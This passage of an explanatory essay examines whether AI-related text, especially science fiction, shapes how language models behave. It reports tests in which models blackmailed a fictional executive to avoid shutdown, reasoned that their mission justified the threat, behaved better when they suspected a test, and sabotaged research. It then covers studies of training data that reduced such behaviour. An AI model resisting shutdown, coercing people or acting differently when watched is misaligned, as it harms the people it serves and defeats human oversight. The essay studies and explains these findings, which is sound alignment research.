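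Companies then train the model to behave as a helpful assistant. Where this later training covers a situation well, the earlier expectations matter less. But if the training consists mostly of polite conversations and the model is then used to run a company's e-mail, it may fall back on what it learned in pretraining. Even if the model is only continuing a story, the e-mails it sends can reach real people.

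### The blackmail test

Anthropic's researchers tested this kind of situation in 2025. They gave a model control of a fictional company's email and told it to serve American interests. The model learned from the messages that an executive named Kyle was going to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. It could accept the shutdown or threaten to expose him.

In results Anthropic published in June 2025, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of trials. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. One model wrote in its reasoning that the threat was "an ethical gray area" but that its mission came first, because it could no longer serve America if it was shut down.

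The blackmailing models show all three traits of the fictional machines on a smaller scale. They read everybody's mail, threaten to reveal a secret, and resist the people in charge.

The researchers built the test to make bad behaviour likely by leaving the model few other ways to protect its goal. They knew of no case in which a model had behaved this way in real use. The 96% rate therefore means that the safety training of several companies failed in the same contrived but understandable situation, not that 96% of office assistants would blackmail their managers.

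The models may also have suspected that the situation was invented. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the situation was real. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the trials in which it concluded that he was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This is some evidence against the idea that the model was knowingly acting in a thriller, because an actor would have no reason to behave better on learning that nobody could get hurt. But the model may have learned that tests reward good behaviour, and a model can follow the pattern of a story without recognising it as one.

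### What "Teaching Claude Why" found

Anthropic's researchers then tried to find out why the models did this and how to stop it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: the models' training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident, lessons from other training might have spread in a harmful way, or a gap in the safety training might have left the models to fall back on their pretraining. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. The safety training for Claude 4 had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with nothing about using tools such as e-mail.

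The researchers mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, because both had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so their pretraining data could not have included accounts of it. They added different kinds of text to the models' training and measured misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims that a model's makers or users did not intend. Most tests gave the model an incentive to blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

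| Text added in training | What they measured | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | Average of the three tests | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | Average of the three tests | 22% | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with explanations | Average of the three tests | 22% | About 1% |
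| Documents about Claude's principles, with stories of admirable AIs | Blackmail only | 65% | 19% |

Examples of the right behaviour reduced misalignment surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the test. Examples that also gave reasons worked much better. The researchers then wrote conversations in which Claude advises a person facing an ethical dilemma but faces no temptation itself. These worked as well as the larger set in the table, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. Claude rewrote each answer to match its "constitution", Anthropic's statement of the principles it should follow. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

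Another drawback of training a model on situations like the test is that the improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations like the blackmail scenario and almost stopped blackmailing people, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5 did. A company that looked only at the blackmail score would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

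In the work most relevant to fiction, the researchers had a model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's principles. None was specifically about blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The stories described the AI's reasons and feelings as well as its actions, including how it set boundaries or stayed calm under criticism. In one experiment, adding about 12,000 of these stories to documents about Claude's principles cut the rates of blackmail and other misbehaviour to between a third and three-quarters of the rates with the documents alone.

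This is good evidence that stories can change how a model behaves, but weaker evidence about which part of a story matters. The researchers think that portraying a psychologically healthy character helped, but admit that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough. A comparison with an equal number of stories about kind humans would show whether the hero has to be an AI.

Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the effect would survive reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good results. They did this with four versions of a smaller model, and the ones that had studied the principles continued to do better than the others. But Anthropic was testing its own models with its own tests, and it changed many other parts of its training before Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% for blackmail and similar misbehaviour. The researchers say this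 score doesn't guarantee safety in other situations.

### A test that removed the discussion of AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), an independent group, went further in *Alignment Pretraining* and trained four models from scratch on different texts. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns), which is tiny by commercial standards. The first model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a word list to remove most discussion of AI, including characters such as HAL, and replaced about 9% of the documents. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% extra about AIs in dangerous situations. In one model's extra text the AIs behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well.

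Each model then answered thousands of questions about what an AI should do in such situations, choosing between a good option and a bad one. The researchers based the questions on articles and textbooks about AI safety. They had also created training documents to match the article questions, about 2,800 for each question in each version, but none for the textbook questions. The figures show how often each model picked the bad option before any training as an assistant.

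| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The textbook questions are the fairer test because the models' training text included nothing written to match them. Text about well-behaved AIs still had a very large effect on these questions, and removing most discussion of AI nearly halved the rate. Extra text about badly behaved AIs made no difference, perhaps because the ordinary text already contained enough of it, or because what the models learned from it didn't carry over to new situations.

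Random guessing would pick the bad choice half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The first model may have failed to learn any clear preference rather than learned to be treacherous. An average can also hide strong preferences, because a model could reliably choose badly on some subjects and well on others.

The researchers then trained all four models as assistants in the same way. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly on 34% of the article questions, and the one with extra good examples on 9%. The model with extra bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one, the opposite of what would happen if bad examples simply made models worse. The researchers suggest that a model which has seen more bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

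Adding good examples late in training worked nearly as well, so a company could use the method without retraining a model from scratch. The method lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. The researchers could not afford to repeat their training runs to measure how much the results vary by chance. Their models were also too weak to work as agents, so the researchers could test only whether the models chose bad answers to written questions, not whether they would actually blackmail someone.

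### Did science fiction cause the blackmail?

Together, the two studies show that text about AI can change what models do, at least in tests. Neither shows that science fiction originally caused Claude's blackmail, although the headlines suggested it did. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) and Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* both quote Anthropic's more careful statement that it believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That covers novels, but also news reports, forum arguments and research papers about how AI might deceive people. In their technical report, however, Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" picked up its expectations from science fiction.

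Their best evidence for this is a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage cancer research when the scenario gave the AI a different name. The researchers take this as a sign that the model was drawing on its general idea of how AIs behave instead of on the character that Anthropic had trained. Pretraining is the obvious source of that idea, but the test can't distinguish the influence of *Colossus* from that of a newspaper article about it.

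The stories' success as a remedy doesn't settle what caused the blackmail either. The conversations giving advice on other people's dilemmas, such as copyright disputes, worked at least as well, and nobody thinks Claude turned to blackmail because it had read too few of them.

Tice and colleagues came closer to testing the cause because they removed text from the training data. But their filter removed most discussion of AI, not just fiction. To isolate the effect of fiction, researchers would have to remove only the stories, keep the news and research papers, and give the resulting model a test like Anthropic's. Each of the small models took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, and one capable of running an office's e-mail would need far more.

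Other explanations hardly involve stories about AI. The model had a goal and was about to lose the means of pursuing it, so it could have worked out for itself that a threat would help. Pretraining text also contains many human blackmailers, real and fictional. If those were the main influence, removing every rebellious computer from literature would barely change the problem.

Another criticism is that blaming novelists understates the companies' responsibility. Rehak had argued before Anthropic's announcement that talk of AI systems making decisions distracts people from the organisations that design and use them. Anthropic chose to train a model on Jones's and Clarke's books and then give it access to a manager's e-mail. It also decided how much of its safety training should cover tools.

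The reply is that the company can be responsible for a model's behavior even if the text it learned from is a cause. Kutasov and colleagues largely accept this, since their main finding is a gap in Anthropic's own training, which they think the influence of stories filled. Rehak also helps their case by describing language models as recombining patterns from the text they have learned from, without any intentions of their own. If he is right, what that text says about AIs that face being switched off matters a great deal.

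The results also give companies little reason to ban stories about dangerous machines. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and doing both worked about as well as only adding good ones. Many of the useful documents described an AI that considers a harmful act and decides against it, so they had to include a temptation, as a story does.

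However, the friendly machines of older fiction might not be good examples for AI models. Mike and Webmind are kind and brave, but Mike wages war on a government and Webmind removes one from power. A model that learned from them might treat people well and still refuse to let anyone switch it off.
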